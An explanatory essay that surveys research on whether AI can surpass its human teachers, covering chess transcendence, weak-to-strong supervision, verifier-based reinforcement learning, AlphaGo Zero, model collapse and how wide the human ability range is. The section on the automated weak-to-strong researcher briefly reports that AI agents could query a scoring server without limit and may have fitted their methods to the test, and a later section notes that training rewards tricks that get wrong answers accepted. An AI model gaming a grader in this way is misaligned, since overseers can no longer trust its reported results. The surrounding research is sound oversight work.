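A group of people can often answer questions better than its individual members, and a model that imitates the group may gain the same advantage. Suppose many people answer 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them, 60% of people are right, and on the other 20, only 40% are. The average person scores 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. A model that imitates people perfectly, giving each answer as often as they do, also scores 56% on average. But a model that always gives the majority answer gets the 80 questions right and the 20 wrong, so it scores 80%.

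Asking more people of the same kind wouldn't correct the other 20 answers, because most people make the same mistake on them. The majority answers also beat the average person's, but not necessarily the best person's. Somebody who knew 85 of the answers would still outscore the model.

Developers can move a model towards the majority answer by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5, a 60–40 split becomes about 69–31, and at T = 0.1 it becomes about 98–2. In the example, the model's score rises from 56% to 62% and then to 79%, with no further training.

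### Chess players who make different mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea with chess. They use "transcendence" for a model that outperforms every source of its training data. They trained several small language models on human games from the website Lichess to predict the text of the moves. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models' only input was the list of moves so far, without the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board.

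Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always makes its most probable choice, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. On the usual scale, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them, so the 1000 model was much stronger than even the best players in its data.

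Zhang and colleagues also proved that low temperature is necessary for a model to outperform its sources if every source is equally likely to answer any given question. Without it, a perfect imitator only matches its sources' average, which can't exceed the best of them. In the experiment, too, the models beat their sources only at low temperatures.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position will usually not be a blunder.

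The 1500 model did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data wasn't diverse enough. Random errors may explain most of the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they may not explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in a given position did become less varied as the rating cap rose, but they could measure this only in positions that came up often, which left out most of the middle of the game.

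Another possible explanation is that the two successful models both ended up near 1500 because that is about as well as a network of that size can play without seeing the board. Training a much larger network on the same games would help show which explanation is right.

### Combining what different people know

The chess players were all attempting the same task, but people who write about law mostly know different things from people who write about cryptography. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what a model can gain from such differences. They built a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two things, such as a person and a place of death. It contained about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. The names were fictional, so the models couldn't have learned the facts in earlier training.

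They then simulated experts who each had a partly false version of the graph. Where an expert didn't know a fact, the program usually swapped in another entity of the same type, such as the wrong country. The experts "wrote" paragraphs of simple sentences, and the researchers trained a language model on those paragraphs. To test the model, they gave it the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it completed the fact correctly.

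Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can outperform its sources. One is denoising, in which the model cancels out the sources' separate errors, as in the chess study. A model trained on data from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at low temperature, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1.

Experts who are usually wrong can produce a model that is usually right, because the correct answer only has to be the most common one, not the majority. About 20 of the 100 experts give it, while the other 80 scatter their answers over many different entities. On yes-or-no questions, where there is only one way to be wrong, the same experts would produce a model that was almost always wrong. Denoising therefore requires sources that make different errors, however many sources there are.

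In selection, the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right about 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's. Each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field and 20% in the other's, a model that imitates the text perfectly scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, even at a temperature of 1. The proof that low temperature is necessary doesn't apply here, because it assumes the sources are equally likely to answer every question. If both wrote equally often about both fields, the model would score 60%.

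Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing the graph into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each expert knew 10% of the facts in one set of experiments and 1% in another. With enough experts, the model approached perfect accuracy in both. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

That last condition can be hard to meet when people share a misconception. Suppose one expert in a hundred knows the answer to a question and always writes about it, while the other 99 would all give the same wrong answer. If each of the 99 has a 20% chance of writing about it, there will be about 20 wrong statements and one right one. The wrong statements stop outnumbering the right one only when that chance falls to about 1%. On real subjects, people who are wrong don't always keep quiet, so selection won't always work even where an expert exists.

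### Answers that no source knew

Through generalisation, a model can answer questions that none of its sources could. One expert might know who wrote a film's screenplay, and another might know which award that writer received. Neither can say which award the film's screenwriter received, but a model that has learned from both might work it out.

For this harder task, Abreu and colleagues used a larger, one-billion-parameter model. They trained it on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts for which one expert knew both parts. It then had to combine facts from different experts without writing down the intermediate step. It got 34% right. A baseline that ignored the first fact and always guessed the most common answer to the second part, such as the award that appears most often in the graph, got 20%.

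The model had learned nearly all the individual facts but failed to combine them in about two-thirds of cases. Adding more varied phrasing to the paragraphs raised accuracy only to 37%. Adding more examples of combined facts helped more, but the supply was limited because an expert must know both facts to provide such an example.

The study also gives a theoretical argument for why a learner should come to combine facts. Memorising combined facts takes one entry for each, while looking up one fact and then the other takes only the single facts and a rule for joining them. A learner that favours the simplest solution should switch to the second method once the combined examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the complexity of the rule. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 single facts. Unless the rule is very complex, the idealised learner would have answered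 every question correctly, so real training seems to favour simplicity much less than the argument assumes.

Accuracy rose above 60% when the researchers trained the model to name the intermediate entity before answering. This is a basic form of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its steps. It splits the problem into two easier ones, each of which some expert could have answered. So a model that fails to go beyond its sources in a single step may succeed when it can write out the intermediate steps.

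### A weaker teacher and a stronger student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) examines whether people could supervise an AI more intelligent than themselves. In the experiments, a small language model represents the people and teaches a large one, which represents the AI and is more capable than its teacher from the start.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. As a comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave the best performance they could expect from it. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

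(student − teacher) ÷ (best performance − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the best performance is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2. The researchers then changed the training to also reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

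On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little smaller, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. Using models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next, improved the results when the teacher was much smaller than the student.

Students did worst at reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging for the judgement problem, because reward modelling is the task in the experiment closest to how human judges train chatbots. The researchers raised the share to 30–40% by first training the student on the text of the conversations and then stopping the later training at the best moment. But they needed the correct answers to know when to stop, and nobody would have those for a task beyond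 human judgement.

### Why the student doesn't just copy its teacher

A student model does learn its teacher's mistakes to some extent. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited examples, the student should learn to imitate its teacher perfectly, mistakes included. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it picked up the teacher's errors. Oh, Song and Yun found the same pattern in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a mathematical analysis of simple networks with plentiful data. The student corrected the teacher's labels early on, but training it for too long could undo some of the benefit.

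Although larger students had more capacity to copy their teacher's errors, they copied fewer than smaller students did, probably because they had learned more beforehand. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hundreds of versions of language models saved at different points in their initial training. Early versions failed to surpass a weak teacher, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as that training continued. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes how a student could combine difficult general skills from its earlier training with an easier, specialised skill from the teacher.

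On this account, the student is again combining sources. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence for this. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from their teacher's. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, the strongest models will have less to gain from one another, for the same reason that a vote can't correct the 20 shared errors.

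Other explanations don't require the student to know more than its teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher if it approximates the average of the labels the teacher might have given, which removes some of the random variation in any one set. They also find that making the student's predictions more decisive can help, much as low temperature helped the chess models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training method as its teacher. The student sees too few labelled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly, and what it fails to copy may include the teacher's errors.

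The teacher still limits the result. In the theoretical model of Yao and colleagues, the student improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's systematic errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in one kind of simple network, the student's error can shrink to roughly the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. This squared relationship matches a lower bound from earlier work, so a student in that setting can't do much better. In other conditions, the paper found no improvement.

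These students had also read a great deal of human text. Burns and colleagues warn that it probably included material much like the test questions, so the weak teacher may mostly have shown the student which of its existing abilities to use. The study therefore shows that a model can outperform a poor teacher after learning from better ones, which is a much weaker result than outperforming people. This concern is smaller in one of their experiments, where a network previously trained only on images without human labels did much better than the older network that labelled examples for it.

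The weak result on reward modelling may also depend on the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used similar data on which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude then found methods that recovered up to 97%. One method that recovered 93% relied heavily on the student's own knowledge, for example by checking whether it still chose the same answer when the order of the two was reversed.

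The 97% is probably too optimistic, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers, so they may have fitted their methods to the test. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, they found no significant improvement.

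### Beyond what the sources know together

A learner can exceed each of its sources by combining them. The experiments show this for several kinds of combination, but they provide much less evidence that a learner can exceed all of its sources together. In the denoising experiment, the experts as a group knew practically everything. If each of 100 experts knows a random 20% of the facts, the chance that none of them knows a particular fact is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. The model scored just over 80%, far above any single expert but below what the group knew.

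The chess models faced situations that were new to their sources. After about the sixteenth move, most positions in the data occur only once, so a model in the middle of a game usually has no record of what anyone did there and has to apply what it learned from similar positions. Still, many people play at a rating of 1500, and a team of weaker players voting on each move might play about as well. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions that human experts couldn't devise.

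The generalisation experiment comes closest to going beyond the group, since no expert could answer the combined questions. But every answer followed from two facts that experts had written down. The test included about 65,000 such answers, more than the number of single facts in the whole graph, and longer chains of facts would produce more.

But mistakes accumulate along those chains. If a model combined facts correctly 60% of the time and had to do so five times in a row, it would reach the right answer about 8% of the time. It would also need some way to tell that answer from the wrong ones, which imitation alone doesn't provide.

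This makes it hard to say where people's collective knowledge ends. Every provable theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so in one sense a new proof only combines what is known. Finding the right combination among an enormous number of useless ones is difficult. The two-step questions specified which facts to connect, so they hardly tested the model's ability to do this. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out what they call "skill discovery".

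A model may be able to correct even the 20 shared errors. People who answer a question wrongly may know other things that contradict their answer, and a model that combined those facts could detect a conflict that a vote would miss. But if nobody has observed the missing fact and it doesn't follow from anything people know, the model has to get it from outside the human examples.

A model trained only on old text could provide a more direct test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model with 13 billion parameters that learned only from text written before 1931. Researchers could give it the evidence available in 1930 and ask it to work out something that scientists discovered later. If no later text had slipped into its training data, a correct answer would be good evidence that a model can go beyond the combined knowledge of its sources. A failure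 would be weaker evidence that it can't, because the model is small by current standards.

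## Can a system keep improving once human examples run out?

A system that has learned all it can from human examples can still try things and find out whether they work. It needs a way to score its attempts, and with a verifier, no person has to judge them. The scored attempts are new data, and the system can produce as many as its hardware allows.

### How a verifier teaches

In one round of training, a language model attempts the same problem several times, and its answers vary because it samples from its probabilities. The verifier scores each attempt. The training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable, and moves on to the next problem.

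A common method, GRPO, scores each attempt at a problem relative to the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two attempts in eight succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When the model's chance of success is 1% per attempt, all eight fail 92% of the time. The model also learns nothing from a problem it always solves, so training works best on problems it sometimes solves.

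In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against itself. Its opponent improves whenever it does, so the game stays at the right difficulty. The rules determine who wins, so the system doesn't need human examples or human judges.

### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and began by playing at random.

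AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. Training repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. The network's probabilities steer the search towards promising moves, and its forecasts score the positions that the search reaches.
2. The program picks a move, favouring those that the search explored most, and plays both sides until the game ends.
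3. The program applies the rules to determine the winner.
4. The training program adjusts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its forecasts towards the actual result.
5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it takes over. Its searches are then stronger, and so are the games it learns from.

The network always has a better player to learn from, because a search that looks ahead usually finds stronger moves than the network alone. After a longer training run, the program had a chess-style rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it. The search supplies the examples that human experts supplied for the original AlphaGo, and it improves as the network improves.

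After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol and won 100 games to 0. This doesn't prove that human games had held the older version back, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 rating points.

To isolate the effect of human examples, DeepMind trained a network of the same design as the self-taught AlphaGo Zero to predict moves in amateurs' games. This human-trained network predicted professionals' moves correctly 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero also forecast the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. It apparently judged the professionals' positions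 better, even though it agreed less often with their moves.

Imitation alone was therefore worse than self-play alone, but a system can also start with imitation and continue with self-play. AlphaGo Master did this, using the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human examples clearly hadn't kept it at human level. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. The human examples may have left Master with habits that self-play didn't fully remove, but Master also relied on some features that its programmers had designed by hand, and we can't tell from the match which of the two made the difference.

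People still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, matched its network's structure to the board and designed its learning algorithm. The rules were unusually helpful because they describe exactly what every move does, so the program could simulate any number of games without ever being wrong about the outcome.

### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton want to extend this kind of learning beyond games. In their account, reinforcement learning first mastered closed problems with exact rewards but couldn't solve open-ended ones. Language models then handled a wide range of tasks but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton think AI can now do both.

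"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems in a formal language. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The paper argues that artificial examples from any fixed procedure will soon be too easy for the system that learns from them, so the data has to improve as the system does.

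Outside mathematics, "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that an AI should act over months or years and learn from measurements such as exam results, costs or heart rates. People would still choose the goals. If a user wanted to get fitter, a separate neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward for the AI, and the user's reports of satisfaction would gradually correct the combination. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning. But the feedback wouldn't correct the reward if the user couldn't tell that the measurements had stopped tracking fitness.

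Learning from real-world results would also be slow. AlphaGo Zero got the results of 4.9 million games in three days, while a fitness assistant that got one result a month from each of a million users would need about five months to collect as many. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that even if an AI helps design a drug, somebody still has to run the trials, and they suggest that such delays may slow self-improvement. Most of the successes they list come from games, simulations and mathematics, where results arrive quickly, so the claim that AI will do equally well where results arrive slowly is still a prediction.

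### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even in mathematics, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new. It might only make the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already give occasionally.

One way to find out is to let the original model, called the base model, try each problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

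1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving a problem within 100 tries. A model's pass@k is the share of problems it solves within k tries.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after training with a verifier. The table shows the results for a model with seven billion parameters on competition mathematics problems it hadn't trained on.

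| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single try, but reduced the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 tries. On a 30-problem mathematics exam, the base model solved 23 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of programming problems, the trained model could solve one problem that the base model couldn't, but could no longer solve four that the base model could.

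With so many tries, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so luck doesn't explain the result.

The researchers conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do. In distillation, by contrast, a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries they tested. In these experiments, learning from a stronger model extended what the model could do, while training with only a verifier did not.

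Their figures are more mixed than their summary suggests. On an easier set of problems, the base model solved 96.2% within 256 tries. The trained model solved 97.2% after 150 training steps and 95.4% after 450. One of the six training algorithms they compared finished slightly ahead of the base model on all three sets of problems. Differences of a point or less may be noise, but they are not evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

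Yue and colleagues suggest why language models differ from AlphaGo Zero. A Go player has at most 362 options on each turn, including passing, and every game has a winner. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step, so one that started at random would write correct proofs too rarely to learn from them. If the model first learns to imitate people, some of its attempts succeed, which gives it something to learn from. But imitation also keeps its attempts close to what people write. Most departures are nonsense, and later training suppresses them. A new way of reasoning would have to come up by chance before the verifier could reward it.

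### Problems at the edge of reach

The main reply in 2025 came from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that this method extended what models could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles with two-dimensional shapes made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports a result of its own on a family of puzzles for which the base model never produced a complete solution in 128 tries. After training in several stages, the model solved the whole family.

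A model that fails all 128 tries at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. But going from almost never solving a problem to always solving it is a much larger change than Yue and colleagues found.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why experiments disagree. The researchers controlled what the models learned at each stage, so they knew how the later tasks compared with the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 by up to 42% when the tasks were slightly harder than those in the initial training. The gain disappeared when the tasks were already familiar or much too hard. On the harder tasks, models did better when the researchers used part of the same computing budget for an intermediate stage between the initial training and reinforcement learning.

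A model can gain and lose abilities at the same time during training. According to *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model newly solved 5.4% of problems after standard training but could no longer solve another 6.3% that the base model could. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found that losses outnumbered real gains and hid them. Restricting the updates to the hardest problems raised the model's pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. A fall in the total number of problems solved is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing new, because too much practice on problems it could already solve may have made it forget other things.

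Other results support the more sceptical view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. Much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the study describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning. In Verma's experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

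In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that their one-billion-parameter model solved 94.5% of problems within 256 tries at the start of training and 96.9% at the end, whereas Yue and colleagues had mostly found a decline. Bangera and Gupta still conclude that the model already had the knowledge, partly because their tests of whether it internally recognised reasoning mistakes gave about the same results throughout training.

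Neither a rise nor a fall in pass@256 settles whether a model has gained a new ability, because 256 is an arbitrary number of tries. If a model's chance of solving a problem goes from 0.1% to 1% per try, its chance within 256 tries goes from 23% to 92%. This could be called a new ability or a rare success that has become more common. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough tries, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

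The distinction matters least for long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the chain about once in 27,000 tries. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model hasn't learned any new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that were practically out of reach. Much of human expertise probably works the same way.

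Improvement still has a hard limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites a proof that this family of algorithms can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. The review describes a current consensus that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Training is also riskiest near that edge. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that when the base model rarely solves a problem, training on a limited number of attempts can eliminate those rare successes. Its remedy is to keep the model close to its original behaviour on such problems until correct answers are more common.

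Most of these experiments used smaller models and much shorter training runs than the leading AI companies do. The results are good evidence about the mechanism but weak evidence about how much improvement the largest training runs could get from it.

### Tasks that the model sets itself

If a model learns most at the edge of its ability, it needs a steady supply of problems that get harder as it improves. People can write such problems, but then the model depends on human teachers again.

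*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, has one model both set and solve problems. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output. The model has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer. As problem-setter, the model earns 1 minus the solver's average success rate, but nothing if the solver always fails. A problem that the solver gets right one time in eight earns 0.875, and one that it always gets right earns zero. This rewards problems that are hard but not impossible.

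Zhao and colleagues reported that their models did better overall on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, which gave them the ability to set sensible problems.

The reward also measures difficulty, not usefulness. Countless programs have output that is hard to predict but not worth knowing. Lenat's AM relied on human heuristics to decide which discoveries were interesting, whereas *Absolute Zero* uses a rule about difficulty instead. This works if practice on arbitrary code improves reasoning in general, as the mathematics results suggest, but the rule can't direct the model towards a particular scientific question.

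Developers can also get more out of the human text they already have. Yang and colleagues describe a web crawler that chooses pages using a model's estimate of how useful each would be for training. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection after visiting 21% of the pages.

In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Zitong Yang (2026) argues that people limit today's models in three ways: models learn inefficiently from small, specialised collections of text, they depend on a finite stock of human data, and their training uses only algorithms that human researchers have found. He describes an experiment on each.

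In the first, a model expands a small collection of documents into a much larger and more varied one, and another model learns from the result. In the second, a model with a fixed amount of human text generates more text for its own initial training, without copying from an existing chatbot. In the third, AI searches for better learning algorithms by proposing ideas and running them. Yang reports that it can cover more possibilities than researchers could explore by hand.

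The first two experiments make better use of what people wrote. Restating a document in a hundred ways can help a model learn its contents and connect them, but it can't add an observation that nobody made. More text can make up for lower quality if the errors are random, like the weak chess players' blunders, but not if the model keeps repeating the same misconception. The third experiment is closer to a seed AI, and it has a test that the other two lack, which is running the algorithm to see whether it works.

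### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on human text, then trained each later model on text from the one before it. In this process, which they called model collapse, rare content disappeared first, and the later models wrote increasingly poor text.

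A system that learns from its own output can lose variety even if nobody introduces an error. If we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, we can estimate the curve's centre and spread from them, draw 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. With the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round, because a small sample tends to miss the extremes. About 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

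If each round adds its new numbers to the old ones instead of replacing them, the original numbers stay in the pool and each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. The expected loss of variance then never exceeds about 1.6%, however many rounds follow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that keeping the original data and adding to it also prevented collapse in language models.

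Developers can usually keep their original data, so model collapse is no reason to expect AI progress to reverse when human text runs out. But keeping that data is not enough to make models improve. In the bell curve example, the pool never contains more information about the true curve than the first 100 numbers did. A verifier adds new information through the results of its checks. A model that generates a thousand proofs and trains only on those that pass a proof checker is learning from the checker as well as from itself.

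### Cheap, reliable checks

Harder problems need a more reliable verifier. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the rewards go to correct answers. If it accepted only one in every 10,000 wrong answers, 99% of the rewards would go to correct ones. A weak verifier also becomes less reliable as training continues, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, including any trick that gets wrong answers accepted.

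Games have nearly perfect verifiers. Proof checkers are almost as good at establishing that a proof is valid, though they don't measure whether the theorem was worth proving. Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Experiments can settle questions that human opinion can't, but many are slow or expensive. For a legal strategy or a philosophical argument, there may be no measurement that everybody accepts, so the AI still depends on human judges and is constrained by their limits.

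Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with the prime factors of a large number. An AI can go furthest beyond its teachers on problems like this, if it finds correct answers often enough to learn from them.

Parts of AI research are like this. An AI can test a new training method by training a small model with it and measuring the result, without asking anyone's opinion. Testing the same method on a full-sized model costs far more, and the small test can mislead, as it did with the method that brought no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. How far an AI can improve its own design without human judgement therefore depends partly on how often results from small models hold for large ones.

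## Does progress change speed as AI passes through the human range?

If human level is nothing special, a graph of AI ability over time will have no bend in the human range. If human teachers limit or slow the AI's progress, the line will bend downward near the point where the AI has learned what people know, or where they can no longer judge its work. If self-improvement takes over, the line will bend upward, but only once AI matches the people who design it, so beating people at chess or medical diagnosis wouldn't be enough. The threshold view is harder to test this way because a small, smooth rise in test scores could take an AI past Hall's threshold. The change would appear in what the AI went on to discover, perhaps without any bend in the scores.

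### How wide is the human range?

AI improving at a steady rate could cross the human range in a week or in fifty years, depending on how wide the range is. Yudkowsky thought it was very narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on Read the Sequences, he drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left-hand end, and the line running far to the right. His reason was that both humans have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein has at most some minor genetic tweaks, while the chimpanzee's brain design differs far more from either of theirs. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* says that people will see powerful AI coming well in advance if the range is wide, but will get little warning if it is narrow.

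Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, rejected this argument in 2015. She imagined a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon. But someone who has built a crawling car from scratch may be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car. Similarly, a dull person and a genius may have the same excellent design, with more broken parts in the dull person.

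Genetics makes this plausible. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. The balance between the two would produce a spread of intelligence no matter how hard it is to design a better brain, so the spread is little evidence of how much work AI developers have left. Grace's reply removes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a fast crossing of the human range, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow.

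One reader asked her whether computers might quickly become better instances of the same design. She answered that it would be strange for developers to have a good design but only broken copies of it. That was a fair answer in 2015, but it is less convincing for today's language models. When reinforcement learning takes a model from solving a problem once in a hundred tries to solving it routinely, the developers are doing something closer to repairing a broken copy than to inventing a new design.

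People's performance varies a great deal on many tasks. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. It also cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Some of that variation comes from training and motivation, so it may overstate the differences in underlying ability.

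Scott Alexander found the mutation argument incomplete because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he considered three other explanations for why computers had spent decades in the human range.

One possible explanation is that people use their brains very inefficiently for tasks like chess. Alexander compared this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only plays Minecraft, and who builds a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A bad chess player might then be close to the worst possible player, despite having an extraordinary brain. But driving uses abilities that brains evolved for, such as recognising objects and coordinating movement, and self-driving cars also seemed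 stuck between the worst and best human drivers when he wrote.

Another explanation is that computers are far above us at some parts of a task and far below us at others, and the average happens to fall in the human range. Alexander thought this was true but was surprised that it happened so often.

Alexander's last explanation is that the human range really is enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to get from 0 to 20 and continues at that pace, it needs another 7.5 years to reach the village idiot and 37.5 more to reach Einstein. He pointed out that this would also be alarming, because if evolution took our ancestors so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

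### How long AI took to cross it

AI Impacts (2020) tried to date the crossing for a number of skills. The table gives the results for six.

| Skill | Part of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
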